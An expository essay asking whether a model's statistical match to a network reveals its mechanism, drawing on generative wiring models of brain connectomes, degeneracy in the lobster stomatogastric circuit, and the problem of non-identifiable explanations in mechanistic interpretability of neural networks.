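# Whether Matching a Network's Statistics Reveals Its Mechanism: Connectome Models and AI Interpretability

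## What it means to infer a mechanism from a match

Neuroscientists who study the wiring of brains and computer scientists who study the inner workings of artificial neural networks often reason in the same way. They build a simpler model that reproduces something a brain or network does, or a pattern it shows. If the model matches well, they tend to conclude that the system works as the model does. But several different models may match equally well, and then the match does not reveal the mechanism, which is the set of parts and operations that actually produces the phenomenon rather than any set that could.

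In research on brain wiring, the match is usually statistical. A program grows an artificial network, and the researcher compares the network's overall properties with those of a real brain. In mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal computations, the researcher compares the network's outputs or internal states with those of a proposed explanation. The argument that both fields face the same problem draws on two literatures, and neither field has established it. One obvious difference is that a modeller writes down the rule by which an artificial brain network grows, whereas nobody writes down what a trained AI system computes. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

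### Two kinds of network

A network, or graph, is a set of nodes joined in pairs by edges. A connectome is a map of a nervous system as a network, with neurons or brain regions as nodes and the connections among them as edges. The degree of a node is the number of edges it has. Its clustering is the fraction of pairs of its neighbours that are also joined by an edge, from 0 to 1. Both are properties of the network's topology, which is its pattern of connections regardless of where the nodes are. Topography concerns location, such as which brain regions have the most connections.

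Betzel and Bassett (2017), in *Generative models for network neuroscience*, call compiling such statistics "fact collecting", because describing a network gives little insight into how it grew. They review an alternative, the generative network model, which is a program that grows an artificial network by adding edges according to a wiring rule. The rule is a formula for how likely two nodes are to receive an edge at each step. In a very simple rule, this probability falls with distance in proportion to e^(−βD), where D is the distance between the nodes and β ≥ 0 is a number the modeller adjusts until the artificial networks resemble the real one.

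An artificial neural network is also a graph, but here we are interested in the signals that pass along its edges. Each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal passing through it. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. Each unit has a value, called its activation, which changes with the input and depends on the weights and on the activations that feed into it. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers think carries out one behaviour. They judge a circuit largely by its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full network's output.

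Researchers can also interfere with a network. In ablation, they disable a component, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to an average value, and check whether the output changes. In an interchange intervention, or activation patching, they replace a component's activation with its value on another input. Suppose a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The researcher runs the model on the same sentence about Italy and stores the activations, then reruns the sentence about France with one of the stored activations inserted. If the answer changes to "Rome", that activation carried information about the country. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the choice of replacement value can change the result, and therefore the circuit that a researcher recovers.

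### Degeneracy and identifiability

Biologists use the word degeneracy when different structures perform the same function or yield the same output. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001) that it is pervasive in living things, and they distinguished it from redundancy, in which identical structures do the same job. Two identical pumps in a cellar are redundant, while a pump and a person with a bucket are degenerate because they empty the cellar in different ways. Someone who finds the cellar dry and credits the wrong pump is mistaken only about the location, but someone who credits a pump when a person used the bucket has inferred the wrong mechanism.

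The standard example of degeneracy, repeated by Bernard (2023) in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, is the genetic code, in which several different codons specify the same amino acid. According to *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, Edelman applied the idea to 22 phenomena, from the genetic code to human communication. Degeneracy has practical consequences in medicine, where tremor can come from faulty circuits in either the basal ganglia or the cerebellum and look identical in the clinic (*Pursuit of biomarkers of brain diseases*). In recent AI research, Makou and colleagues use the term, by analogy with Edelman and Gally, for different circuits that do the same work inside one language model.

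Degeneracy is a property of a system, whereas identifiability concerns what an investigator can conclude about it. Identifiability holds when the evidence and the accepted criteria leave only one explanation. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the observations determine its parameters uniquely. Someone who can measure only the sum of two numbers cannot recover the numbers, however precise or numerous the measurements, but also measuring the difference would determine both. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, applied the term to explanations of neural networks and found, in networks small enough to search exhaustively, that many incompatible explanations passed the usual tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this use of the term a conceptual analogy for now, because interpretability lacks the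 explicit statistical formulation that the term presupposes.

The same paper traces the problem to two sources, underspecification and overdetermination. Underspecification means that the observations are insufficient to choose among the explanations, as when many different computations would give the same outputs for the same inputs. Overdetermination means that the system contains several pathways, each sufficient to produce the behaviour, so a researcher can ablate one and see no change because another takes over. Narrowing the class of admissible explanations helps with underspecification, while overdetermination calls for richer questions, typically more targeted interventions.

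### An example with six nodes

A match on a network statistic rules out some networks but not others, as an example with six nodes shows. Joining the nodes in a circle gives a ring with six edges. Joining nodes 1, 2 and 3 to one another, and nodes 4, 5 and 6 to one another, gives two separate triangles, also with six edges. Every node has degree 2 in both graphs, so no degree statistic can distinguish them. Clustering can, because it is 0 in the ring, where a node's two neighbours are not joined to each other, and 1 in the triangles, where they are.

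Degree is still worth measuring. Six nodes allow 15 edges, so there are 5,005 ways to place six edges among them. Every node has degree 2 in only 70 of these, so matching degree excludes more than 98% of the candidates. The remaining 70 have two quite different shapes, with 60 being rings with the nodes in various orders and ten being pairs of triangles. Matching clustering as well leaves only the ten pairs of triangles, which share one topology and differ only in which nodes are grouped together.

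Suppose the observed network is the pair of triangles, and we want to know how it grew. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 lie close together on the left and carry chemical label X. Nodes 4, 5 and 6 lie close together on the right and carry label Y. The two candidate rules are "link nodes that are close" and "link nodes with the same chemical label". Both produce the same six edges, so no statistic of the finished graph can distinguish them. More specimens would not help as long as closeness and label coincide in all of them.

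Moving one node can help tell the two rules apart. Suppose we move node 3 into the right-hand group before any edges form, and it keeps label X. The label rule produces the same two triangles, though one now spans the gap between the groups. The closeness rule links node 3 to nodes 4, 5 and 6 and leaves nodes 1 and 2 linked only to each other, so the graph has seven edges instead of six. We have to move the node before the edges form because moving it afterwards would not change which nodes are linked. The test also only distinguishes rules that predict different outcomes. If the triangles reappear, we can reject the closeness rule, but a rule that links nodes born at the same time would fit as well as the label rule, provided that nodes 1, 2 and 3 were born together and nodes 4, 5 and 6 were born together at another time.

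### The same point in odds

Most wiring rules involve chance, so a rule yields the observed statistics with some probability and not always or never. Take three rules, with invented figures: A produces the observed statistics with probability 0.30, B with probability 0.28 and C with probability 0.01. By Bayes' rule, the odds between A and B after the match are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities:

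P(A | match) / P(B | match) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(match | A) / P(match | B)]

The match is 30 times as probable under A as under C, but only about 1.07 times as probable under A as under B. Someone who started with equal confidence in all three rules would end with about 51% for A, 47% for B and 2% for C. The match nearly rules out C but barely changes the odds between A and B. A biologist who favoured B over A by four to one on other grounds would still favour it by about 3.7 to one.

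C might well be a null model, meaning one built without the proposed mechanism, such as a network with purely random wiring. If so, a study showing that A fits far better than chance has compared A only with C, and an advocate of B could publish nearly the same result for B.

More data would slowly help distinguish A from B. If independent networks all showed the match, their ratios would multiply, and 44 of them would take the odds of A over B past 20 to one. But the ratio between the closeness rule and the label rule is exactly 1, and it stays at 1 after any number of specimens. Weak discrimination therefore differs from a failure of identifiability, even if a single good fit looks the same in both cases.

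The calculation also covers only the rules on the list. A fourth rule that nobody had thought of might produce the statistics with probability 0.60. Betzel and Bassett raise this worry about fitting wiring rules to human brain networks. They note that nobody can test every possible model, and they think some untested models would probably do better than the current favourites.

### The rhythm of the lobster's stomach

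The classic biological case concerns neural activity, and its alternatives are different settings of one circuit rather than different rules of growth. In crustaceans, a small cluster of neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion generates the pyloric rhythm, a repeating three-part firing pattern. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely an animal must tune its neurons and synapses to get this rhythm. They reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. Each synapse could take one of five or six strengths, from no effect to 100 nanosiemens (a unit of electrical conductance), enough to dominate the receiving cell. Each neuron came in five or six versions with different membrane properties. They then simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

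About a fifth of them, 4,047,375, fired periodically in the right order. The team then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters, requiring 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, to fall within two standard deviations of the animals' average. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total. They included all 150 possible combinations of neuron versions, and six of the seven synapses appeared at every strength tested.

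The seventh synapse, from the neuron called LP to the one called PY, did not. It exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits and never exceeded 30, and it is also weak in the living animal. Prinz and colleagues then compared narrower groups of circuits, whose rhythms agreed to within 10% on all 15 features. The fast, medium and slow groups used different versions of the pacemaker neuron, but most synapses still varied over the full range. A match in output can therefore tightly constrain one part of a mechanism while leaving other parts almost unconstrained, and only a survey of the alternatives shows which parts are constrained.

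Prinz and colleagues call their simplified models "semi-realistic". They also note that a real pyloric circuit has to work under a variety of chemical modulators, which could reduce the number of acceptable circuits. But *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* later reported that parameters varied widely in another kind of model circuit too. Every circuit in one collection had the same firing order and similar timing, yet seven of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of their allowed range.

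Degeneracy of this kind also undermines the routine experimental practice of averaging. Bernard imagines an imprecise machine that solves x² = 4 and returns values near 2 about half the time and near −2 the other half. The average is close to zero, which is not a solution. He then takes two circuits from the lobster study with almost identical rhythms and considers a drug that blocks one potassium current. The current matters to the rhythm in one circuit, but blocking it may have no effect in the other. Averaging over many animals would hide this difference in response, which is the best evidence that the circuits differ. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* argues more generally that perturbations can reveal variation that normal activity conceals. Another response to degeneracy is to estimate the whole range of settings compatible with the data instead of searching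 for a single best fit. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* presents a method for doing this and applies it to 31 parameters of the crab's pyloric circuit.

### Possible and actual mechanisms

Betzel and Bassett treat a wiring rule as a possible mechanism if a model built on it reproduces the network of interest, but they don't take the match as proof that the rule is the actual mechanism. Their example is Rentian scaling, a regular relationship between the number of processing elements in a part of a network and the number of its connections, found in both brains and computer circuits. Many processes that work differently at different scales produce this relationship, so its presence at every scale doesn't show that a single process, such as pressure to keep wires short, operates uniformly across them. They also note that a rule that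 merely favours short connections yields high clustering, so a brain with high clustering need not have grown by a rule that favours clustering itself.

Craver's philosophy of science paper *When mechanistic models explain* (2006) contrasts how-possibly models, which describe parts and activities that might produce a phenomenon, with how-actually models, which describe the ones that do. How-plausibly models fall between the two and fit more or less well with what is known about the parts. Craver credits the distinction to Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000). He observes that a pair of sticks with logarithmic scales will multiply numbers correctly, but most people do not multiply that way.

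Craver's main case is the model of the nerve impulse that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. Their equations predict the shape and speed of the impulse very well. One term, m³h, governs the flow of sodium into the cell. It can be read as describing three particles that must move into position and a fourth that must not block the way, and Hodgkin and Huxley had something like this in mind. They nevertheless wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism", because equations of a quite different form could have fitted their data equally well. They could have used one variable for sodium, but chose two because the curves were easier to fit. Other researchers found the mechanism later by proposing several molecular accounts, eliminating some by experiment and theory, and eventually isolating the proteins that let the ions through. Parts of the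 equations do correspond roughly to features of these proteins, which Craver regards as good fortune. That may be too severe, since a model can be right about more than its fit can show, but nobody could have known from the fit alone that this one was.

Interpretability has a similar distinction. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where its steps match the network's internal ones. Explanatory faithfulness presupposes that the network contains a definite explanation to be found, and the paper argues that there is exactly one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is more pragmatic and treats explanations as useful models for prediction and control. On that view, two explanations with different content may both be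 acceptable, at least until they disagree about a case that matters to someone.

Craver also defends how-actually models on practical grounds, so he is closer to the pragmatists than his talk of real mechanisms suggests. Users can predict the effects of a wider range of changes from an explanation that describes the underlying mechanism, including changes under which the familiar regularities no longer hold. Anyone who wanted to alter the wiring of the six nodes would have to know whether to move them or relabel them.

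## How wiring rules are fitted to brain networks

*Generative models of the human connectome* (Betzel, Avena-Koenigsberger and colleagues, 2016) set out a procedure for fitting wiring rules to real brain networks, which later studies adapted. The study's data came from diffusion MRI, which measures how water moves through the brain. Water moves more easily along nerve fibres than across them, so software can trace probable fibre paths, called streamlines. The nodes were 108 regions of the right hemisphere, and two regions counted as connected if at least 27 streamlines ran between them. A typical participant's network had about 576 edges, a tenth of the 5,778 possible.

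### Growing a network one edge at a time

The program starts from a seed network, a small set of edges that it treats as already present. Betzel and colleagues used the 62 edges that all 40 of their main participants shared. The program then adds one edge at a time until the artificial network has as many edges as the real one, so the number of edges is an input to the model, not a prediction. Akarca, Vértes and colleagues (2021) applied the same procedure to children in *A generative network model of neurodevelopmental diversity in structural brain organization*. In one example from their *Supplementary Information*, the program starts with 25 edges and adds 193 to reach the child's actual total of 218.

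The program picks each new edge at random, but some edges are likelier than others. For every pair of regions u and v that have no edge yet, it computes a weight:

P(u,v) = E(u,v)^η × K(u,v)^γ

E is the straight-line distance between the two regions. K measures some relationship between them in the current network, and wiring rules differ in their choice of K. The exponents η (eta) and γ (gamma) set how much distance and K matter. If η is −1, a pair 20 mm apart gets twice the weight of a pair 40 mm apart, and if η is −4, it gets 16 times the weight. If γ is 0, only distance matters. A pair's chance of receiving the next edge is its weight divided by the total weight of all unconnected pairs.

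K can be the product of the two regions' degrees, in which case well-connected regions attract still more connections. It can also be the difference between their degrees, or the number of neighbours they have in common. The version that fitted best in the 2016 study was the matching index, the share of the two regions' neighbours that they have in common:

M(u,v) = (neighbours of both u and v) / (neighbours of u, v or both)

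The count leaves out u and v themselves. The index is 0 if the regions share no neighbours and 1 if they have exactly the same ones. Suppose u has neighbours a, b and c, while v has neighbours b, c, d and e. They share two of the five neighbours, so M is 0.4.

After adding an edge, the program recomputes K for every pair. If the new edge joins v to a, then u and v share three of five neighbours and M rises to 0.6. Distances never change, but an update like this can change which connection is more likely. Suppose v is 40 mm from u, and another region, w, is 20 mm from u. Region w has eight neighbours and shares one of them with u, so their index is 0.1. With η = −0.98 and γ = 0.42, the average values that Betzel and colleagues found for the matching rule, the pair u–v has 91% of the weight of the pair u–w before v gains its edge to a. Afterwards it has 108%, so v becomes the more likely partner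 for u even though it is farther away.

The program also adds a millionth to every K, so pairs without a common neighbour keep a small chance of connecting. With γ at 0.42, a pair with an index of 0.5 gets almost 250 times the weight of an equally distant pair with no shared neighbour, but only a third more than a pair with an index of 0.25. Sharing any neighbour therefore matters far more than sharing many, so the seed strongly influences where the first new edges go.

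Researchers have not agreed on the right seed. Carozza, Akarca and Astle (2023), in *The adaptive stochasticity hypothesis*, describe three practices: using edges that most participants share, using no edges, and choosing edges on theoretical grounds. They built their own seed from scans of newborns because the brain's earliest connections form largely without neural activity, whereas they think the model's later growth reflects interactions that depend on activity.

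### Scoring the result

The next step is to measure how far the artificial network differs from the real one. To compare degree, for example, one calculates the fraction of regions in each network with degree x or less, for every number x. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, or KS, is the largest gap between these two fractions at any x. If 50% of real regions and 62% of artificial ones have at most eight edges, and the gap is nowhere larger, KS is 0.12. KS is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

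Betzel and colleagues calculated KS for degree, clustering, edge length and betweenness centrality, which reflects how many of the shortest routes between other nodes pass through a given node. The misfit score, max(KS), is the largest of the four values, so a good fit on one property cannot make up for a bad fit on another. Many papers call this score energy. The six-node ring and the two triangles have a KS of 0 for degree but 1 for clustering, so their max(KS) is 1. Since the score compares only distributions, it does not measure whether the hubs are in the right places.

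To find the exponents, Betzel and colleagues began with 2,000 random combinations of η and γ, grew a network from each and scored it. They then divided the range of possible values into cells, each containing the points closest to one of the combinations already tried. In later rounds they drew new combinations more often from cells with low scores. By the fifth and last round, a cell with a score of 0.1 was nine times as likely to supply the next combination as a cell with a score of 0.3. This produced 10,000 networks per participant for each rule, and the team analysed the best 100.

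### Thirteen rules compared

The main group was 40 healthy adults in Lausanne, aged 18 to 40. Two American replication groups included 214 people from the Human Connectome Project and 126 from the Nathan Kline Institute in New York. Betzel and colleagues tested thirteen rules. One used distance alone, and the other twelve combined distance with some version of K. These twelve fall into three families. Degree rules use each region's degree, and clustering rules use each region's clustering. Homophily rules, named after the tendency of like to associate with like, depend on whether two regions connect to the same others.

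All twelve combined rules fitted better than distance alone. Clustering rules did better than degree rules, and homophily rules did better than both. The matching index gave the best fit, with an average max(KS) of 0.12, compared with 0.29 for distance alone.

| Average in the main group | Distance alone | Distance and matching index |
|---|---|---|
| KS for degree | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| KS for clustering | 0.29 | 0.11 |
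| KS for betweenness | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| KS for edge length | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| max(KS) | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| η | −4.01 | −0.98 |
| γ | not used | 0.42 |

A wiring rule based on distance alone could not match both the clustering and the edge lengths of real brain networks. A strong distance penalty produces clustering, because two regions that are both close to a third are usually close to each other, so all three tend to connect. But it also removes the long edges that real brains have, and weakening it to restore them destroys the clustering. The best compromise matched neither property, and on edge length it was not significantly better than random wiring.

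The matching index supplies clustering in another way. When two regions share a neighbour, an edge between them completes a triangle, however far apart they are. The distance penalty can therefore be much weaker, which lets more long edges form. With this rule, no single property limited the fit, and each of the four was the worst matched in between 21% and 29% of the best networks.

The distance rule was unlikely to fit best, because each of the other twelve rules reduces to it when γ is 0 and so should do at least as well if the search is thorough. The comparison among those twelve is more informative, because they fitted unequally well even though each had two exponents to adjust. The matching rule's success was consistent across all three groups of participants. The comparison also goes beyond many earlier studies, which Betzel and colleagues point out had tested a proposed rule only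 against random wiring.

### Properties outside the score

The other argument for the method is that the winning rule reproduced some properties it had not been fitted to. Betzel and colleagues compared each participant's connectome with the artificial networks that fitted it best. Across participants, the real and artificial values correlated at 0.93 for average clustering and 0.73 for modularity, a measure of how cleanly a network divides into densely connected groups. The correlation was 0.88 for path length, the average number of steps between two regions, and 0.64 for efficiency, which is higher when paths are shorter. The rule failed on degree assortativity, the tendency of regions to connect to others with a similar number of connections, where the correlation was 0.05. It also did poorly on the length of the longest shortest path between regions, where the correlation was 0.25.

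Some of these successes are better evidence than others. The misfit score already included the distribution of clustering, which determines average clustering, so the figure of 0.93 is hardly an independent test. Path length and efficiency depend heavily on the number of edges, which the program copies from each participant. Modularity is stronger evidence, although it also tends to vary with the number of edges.

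The relationship between edge length and degree provided a better test, because the misfit score includes each separately but not how they relate. In human brains, hubs tend to connect to one another over long distances. On the combined distribution of edge length and degree, the matching rule had a KS of 0.12, compared with 0.37 for distance alone. The thirteen rules ranked in roughly the same order on this test as on max(KS), which makes it less likely that the original ranking was an accident of the chosen score.

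Betzel and colleagues stated that their aim was "not to model the growth and development of the human connectome", which they thought would need a more complicated model with more biological detail. They wanted to describe a network with a rule and two exponents instead of a list of several hundred edges. Degeneracy is not a problem for this purpose, because two rules that compress a network equally well are equally useful. They also accepted that a different misfit score might favour a different rule. Later studies found other rules that fit about as well.

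A compressed description can still be informative about people. Betzel and colleagues fitted the matching rule to the 126 New York participants, aged 7 to 85, and found that the distance penalty was weaker in older people (r = 0.39). The fit also worsened with age, mainly on clustering and edge length. They suggested that older connectomes might be more random or contain proportionally fewer short connections, and their data supported the second explanation more.

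### From description to development

The combination of distance and shared neighbours goes back to Vértes and colleagues (2012), in *Simple models of human brain functional networks*. They wanted to identify the pressures that drive the formation of brain networks. Their networks were functional ones, in which an edge means that the activity of two regions rises and falls together in functional MRI, not that a fibre joins them. Exponents estimated from one group of volunteers also fitted a second group well, and slightly different exponents imitated the abnormal networks of people with schizophrenia reasonably well. Vértes and colleagues expected such a rule to explain many aspects of brain organisation in health and disease.

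In *Low-dimensional morphospace of topological motifs in human fMRI brain networks* (2018), Morgan, Achard, Vértes and colleagues tested the rule on functional networks from 100 people. They counted how often each of the six possible patterns of connection among four nodes occurred. The shared-neighbour rule reproduced the average frequencies to within one standard deviation, although the team had not fitted it to those frequencies. A rule that favoured well-connected regions failed to reproduce them. Networks derived from correlated signals tend to contain extra triangles whatever the underlying wiring, so the team also ran a control with scrambled signals that kept this bias. The control did not reproduce the observed frequencies, so the bias cannot fully explain them.

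Morgan and colleagues inferred that the shared-neighbour rule is closer to the biological mechanism than the rule favouring well-connected regions. That is a fair comparison between the two rules, but it leaves much of the biology open. One possibility they raise is that connections between regions with common inputs may grow stronger while others weaken, because those regions are often active at the same time. In that case, connections would not form on the basis of shared neighbours at all. Another possibility is that similar regions develop during the same period and connect to each other then. The same formula could describe the outcome of either of these quite different mechanisms.

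Akarca and colleagues gave the model a more developmental interpretation in their study of 270 children, who were just under ten on average and many of whom were at risk of developmental difficulties. They tried thirteen rules with 10,000 combinations of exponents, and the matching rule again fitted best. The main findings held in another 140 children. To estimate each child's exponents, they then ran 50,000 more simulations in the narrow range where the matching rule worked well. As in the adult study, the distance penalty was weaker in older participants. The two exponents correlated with performance on cognitive tests about as strongly as direct measures of the connectome did, though both correlations were weak (0.19 and 0.21). Regions with high matching values also tended to have a distinctive pattern of gene expression, involving many genes for communication between neurons.

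Based on these results, Akarca and colleagues describe a trade-off between the costs and benefits of connections that keeps changing as the brain develops. They suggest that the matching rule fits well because it approximates this process, perhaps through the strengthening of connections between neurons that are active together. The associations with age and genes make it less likely that the exponents are arbitrary numbers. But the gene data came from adult brains, and the model was fitted to each child's finished network, with no record of the order in which its connections formed. The order in which the program adds edges is therefore an assumption. Akarca and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not explicitly include time, and they contrast it with a growth model of the worm *C. elegans* that used the known birth times of about 300 neurons.

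They also report that a classifier could not distinguish the simulated networks from the real ones, with an accuracy of about 50%. This adds little, because the classifier used the measures in the misfit score, which the fitting had already matched. Very low scores call for similar caution. *Brain wiring economics, network organisation and population-level genomics* reports an average max(KS) of 0.071 for a related homophily rule in 2,153 people, but this is not directly comparable with the 0.12 of 2016. The 0.071 is an average of each person's best simulation from a search over 74,529 combinations of exponents, whereas the 2016 figure is an average over 100 good simulations. Chance affects a best score, since Akarca and colleagues found that rerunning the program with a child's best exponents changed the score by a standard deviation of 0.045.

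### Neurons in a dish

Researchers can watch a network form among living cells in a dish and interfere with it. In *Homophilic wiring principles underpin neuronal network topology in vitro*, Akarca, Dunn and colleagues (2025) grew neurons from embryonic rat cortex on chips with thousands of electrodes and tracked about 140 neurons per culture. They drew an edge between two neurons that fired close together in time more often than chance would explain, so an edge was not necessarily a synapse. They compared thirteen wiring rules and used no seed network.

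By day 14, homophily rules fitted the rat cultures best, and the matching rule was the best of them. Homophily rules also fitted best in cultures of two types of human neuron. In cultures of dopamine neurons and in slices of organoids, which are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells, a degree rule had the lowest score, but no family of rules was clearly best.

A referee pointed out, in the reviews published with Akarca and colleagues' paper, that every rule fits a randomly wired network well, because setting both exponents to zero turns any of them into random wiring. The evidence for homophily in the rat cultures is therefore that it fitted better than the other rules, since a low score alone would not have been enough.

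With recordings from several days, the team could check the path of growth as well as its end point, which a single scan does not allow. They took the simulation that best fitted each culture on day 14 and compared its earlier stages with the earlier recordings. Modularity fell and efficiency rose in both, and the simulations accounted for 38% of the variance in modularity and 49% in efficiency. However, adding an edge never makes the shortest path between two nodes longer, so efficiency would have risen under any of the rules. The timing was also approximate, because the team treated day 7 as the halfway point of the simulation, but a referee noted that the cultures had less than 1% of their possible edges on day 7 and around 7% on day 14.

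The team then grew nine cultures for two weeks with gabazine, a drug that blocks the receptors through which neurons rapidly inhibit one another, and six without it. They washed the drug out of six of the treated cultures and recorded them again a day later. They considered three possible outcomes: no rule would stand out, a different rule would fit best, or homophily would still fit best but with different exponents. Homophily fitted best again, though it fitted the treated cultures less well than the untreated ones. The distance exponent η moved closer to zero, which made long connections more likely, while γ did not change significantly. After the washout, the fit was indistinguishable from that of the untreated cultures.

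Akarca and colleagues call homophily a "determining factor of neuronal network formation in vitro". The gabazine experiment gives this some support, since the rule still fit best after the drug substantially changed the cells. But the team refitted the exponents to the treated cultures, and the method could have accommodated any of the three outcomes. In the six-node example, the label rule predicted which edges would form after node 3 moved. A comparable test here would fix the rule and its exponents beforehand and predict how the drug changes the network. The fit also recovered after one day without the drug, so the edges may reflect how the neurons were firing at the time more than how they grew their connections.

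## Different wiring rules that fit the same brain statistics

The thirteen rules compared so far used only distances and the growing network's own connections. In *Modeling spatial, developmental, physiological, and topological constraints on human brain connectivity*, Oldham, Fulcher and colleagues (2022) tested some rules that used biological measurements of the brain regions being connected. They doubted that the matching index could describe a real developmental process, because it is unclear how a region could detect which neighbours it shares with another region before the two are connected.

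### Three rules with almost the same score

The new rules favoured connections between regions with similar tissue. One used gene co-expression, which is high when the same genes tend to be active in both regions, based on data for 1,634 genes in donated adult brains. Another compared the ratio of two MRI signals at different depths of the cortex, which roughly tracks myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres. The team fitted these rules and the older ones to 100 adults' left hemispheres, each divided into 100 regions.

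They also scored each person's network using values fitted to the other 99 people, because a rule with more adjustable numbers tends to fit better whether or not it is closer to the truth. Because most connections between regions form before birth, when the brain is much smaller, they made growth versions of the rules. These versions added an equal share of the connections at each stage, using distances from fetal scans at 18 ages, from 21 to 38 weeks of gestation, and finally from the adult brain.

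| Rule | Average max(KS) |
|---|---|
| Distance alone | 0.35 |
| Distance alone, growing brain | 0.34 |
| Distance and matching index | 0.23 |
| Distance and matching index, growing brain | 0.20 |
| Gene co-expression alone | 0.19 |
| Distance and myelin measure | 0.19 |
| Gene co-expression with the effect of distance removed | 0.40 |

Three quite different rules scored within about 0.01 of one another, while distance alone scored 0.15 worse. The gene and myelin rules did better than the matching rule by a statistically significant margin, but the margin is so small that it is only weak evidence that genes or myelin guide the wiring and shared neighbours do not. The rules may also be compatible, because regions with similar gene activity may send fibres to the same targets and share neighbours as a by-product.

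The gene rule did well without a separate distance term because nearby regions tend to have similar gene activity, so the rule already reflects distance. When the team removed this trend, the rule fitted worse than distance alone. They concluded that the particular spatial pattern of gene activity matters for the brain's topology, beyond the steady decline in similarity with distance. A later study by some of the same researchers gives a reason to doubt this.

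### One exponent with two effects

Oldham and colleagues also found a fault in the formula that most earlier studies had used, which multiplies a distance term by a term for the relationship K between two regions. Suppose the distance term is e^(−0.1D), with D in millimetres, and the K term rises from 1 to 3. The weight then rises by 0.74 for two regions 10 mm apart, but by only 0.0007 for two regions 80 mm apart, about 1,100 times less. With realistic values, the team found that K made a practical difference only to connections shorter than about 55 mm. The formula was meant to describe a trade-off in which a connection's value can outweigh its length, but it hardly allowed for this over long distances.

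The formula also makes its own exponents hard to interpret. Raising γ from 1 to 2 means that a pair with a matching index of 0.4 counts four times as much as a pair with 0.2, instead of twice as much. But it also changes how much the matching index counts relative to distance. A fitted value of γ reflects both effects, and nobody can tell from the number alone how much each contributed. The replacement adds the two terms:

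P(u,v) = e^(−ηD) / max(e^(−ηD)) + α × K^γ / max(K^γ)

Each maximum covers only the pairs that are not yet connected, so both terms run up to 1. Now γ sets only the contrast between high and low values of K, and α separately sets how much K matters compared with distance. Earlier studies used the multiplying formula when they found a weaker distance penalty in older people, so that finding doesn't necessarily mean that distance mattered less to how their brains were wired.

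### A rule built on random data

*Coming up short* (Oldham, Fornito and Ball, 2025) used the adding formula to compare ten wiring rules. Seven combined distance with a biological similarity between regions, such as similarity in gene expression, the density of chemical receptors or the layering of the cortex. One used the matching index, and one used distance alone. The tenth was a null model that combined distance with random data.

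To make the random data, the researchers gave each region a random number between 0 and 1. They then replaced each region's number with the average of the numbers in the adjacent regions, and repeated this several times. In the resulting map, nearby regions had similar values, as they do in real biological maps, but the values had no biological meaning. They made 20 such maps and treated two regions as similar if their values rose and fell together across the maps.

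The target was a network of 200 regions in the left hemisphere, averaged over 326 people. After the usual parameter search, the team grew 100 networks with each rule. The random rule had the lowest average max(KS), at 0.166, followed by the matching rule at 0.168 and cortical layering at 0.169. The matching rule produced the best individual networks, with scores as low as 0.11, but its results varied more.

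These differences are too small to rank the three rules, but the result still undermines any claim based on the score. A researcher who tested only cortical layering would have found a respectable fit and might well have credited the layers, but the random rule, a smooth map with no biology in it, fits just as well. This also weakens the earlier inference about gene activity, because a pattern need not be biologically specific to reproduce the topology.

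The team then checked how many of the real connections the artificial networks reproduced. The rules recovered only 28% to 44% on average, and nearly all of these were short. They recovered 50–85% of short connections (under 30 mm), 2–18% of medium ones (30–90 mm), and 0–9% of long ones (over 90 mm). More than 80% of the medium and long connections that the rules added do not exist in the real network. Among pairs of regions more than 60 mm apart, the quarter with the highest predicted probability of connecting were connected in the real network about 6% of the time, compared with about 5% for pairs picked at random.

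The artificial networks' hubs were also in the wrong places. The correlation between a region's degree in the real network and in the artificial ones ranged from −0.48 to 0.18, depending on the rule. Missing long connections largely explain this. When the team counted only the real connections under 30 mm, the resulting degrees correlated at just 0.23 with those in the full network. Removing all connections under 60 mm left only about a quarter of them but barely changed which regions were hubs.

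### How 64 moved connections give the same score

To find out how close a network with a score of 0.166 is to the real one, Oldham, Fornito and Ball moved the real network's connections one at a time, replacing each with a randomly chosen connection of similar length. After 64 moves, the altered network scored 0.166 against the original and still had 97% of the original connections. The best artificial networks had about the same score, but they had less than half of the original connections.

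The rise in the score came almost entirely from clustering. If two regions share five neighbours, the connection between them is part of five triangles, and moving it changes the clustering of all seven regions. Most short connections lie in such dense neighbourhoods, whereas a long connection between regions with no common neighbour is not part of any triangle. Moving only long connections raised the score more slowly than moving short ones, but it reduced the correlation between the original and new degrees faster. The score is therefore most sensitive to short connections, while hub positions depend mainly on longer ones.

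This also explains why so many rules score well. They all penalise distance, so they place most of their connections between nearby regions, where most pairs really are connected. A rule that placed the long connections correctly but the short ones incorrectly would score badly.

People's brains differ, so a rule shouldn't have to reproduce every connection. To measure how much they differ, the team compared the networks of 972 people at the same resolution of 200 regions per hemisphere. The average max(KS) between two people was 0.09. The average overlap, the fraction of connections present in either network that were present in both, was 0.57, so two people shared about 73% of their connections. Their degrees correlated at 0.69. When the team fitted the rules to these individual networks, over 96% of the artificial networks from the matching rule had a max(KS) within the range found between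 real people, but hardly any fell within the human range for connection overlap or degree correlation.

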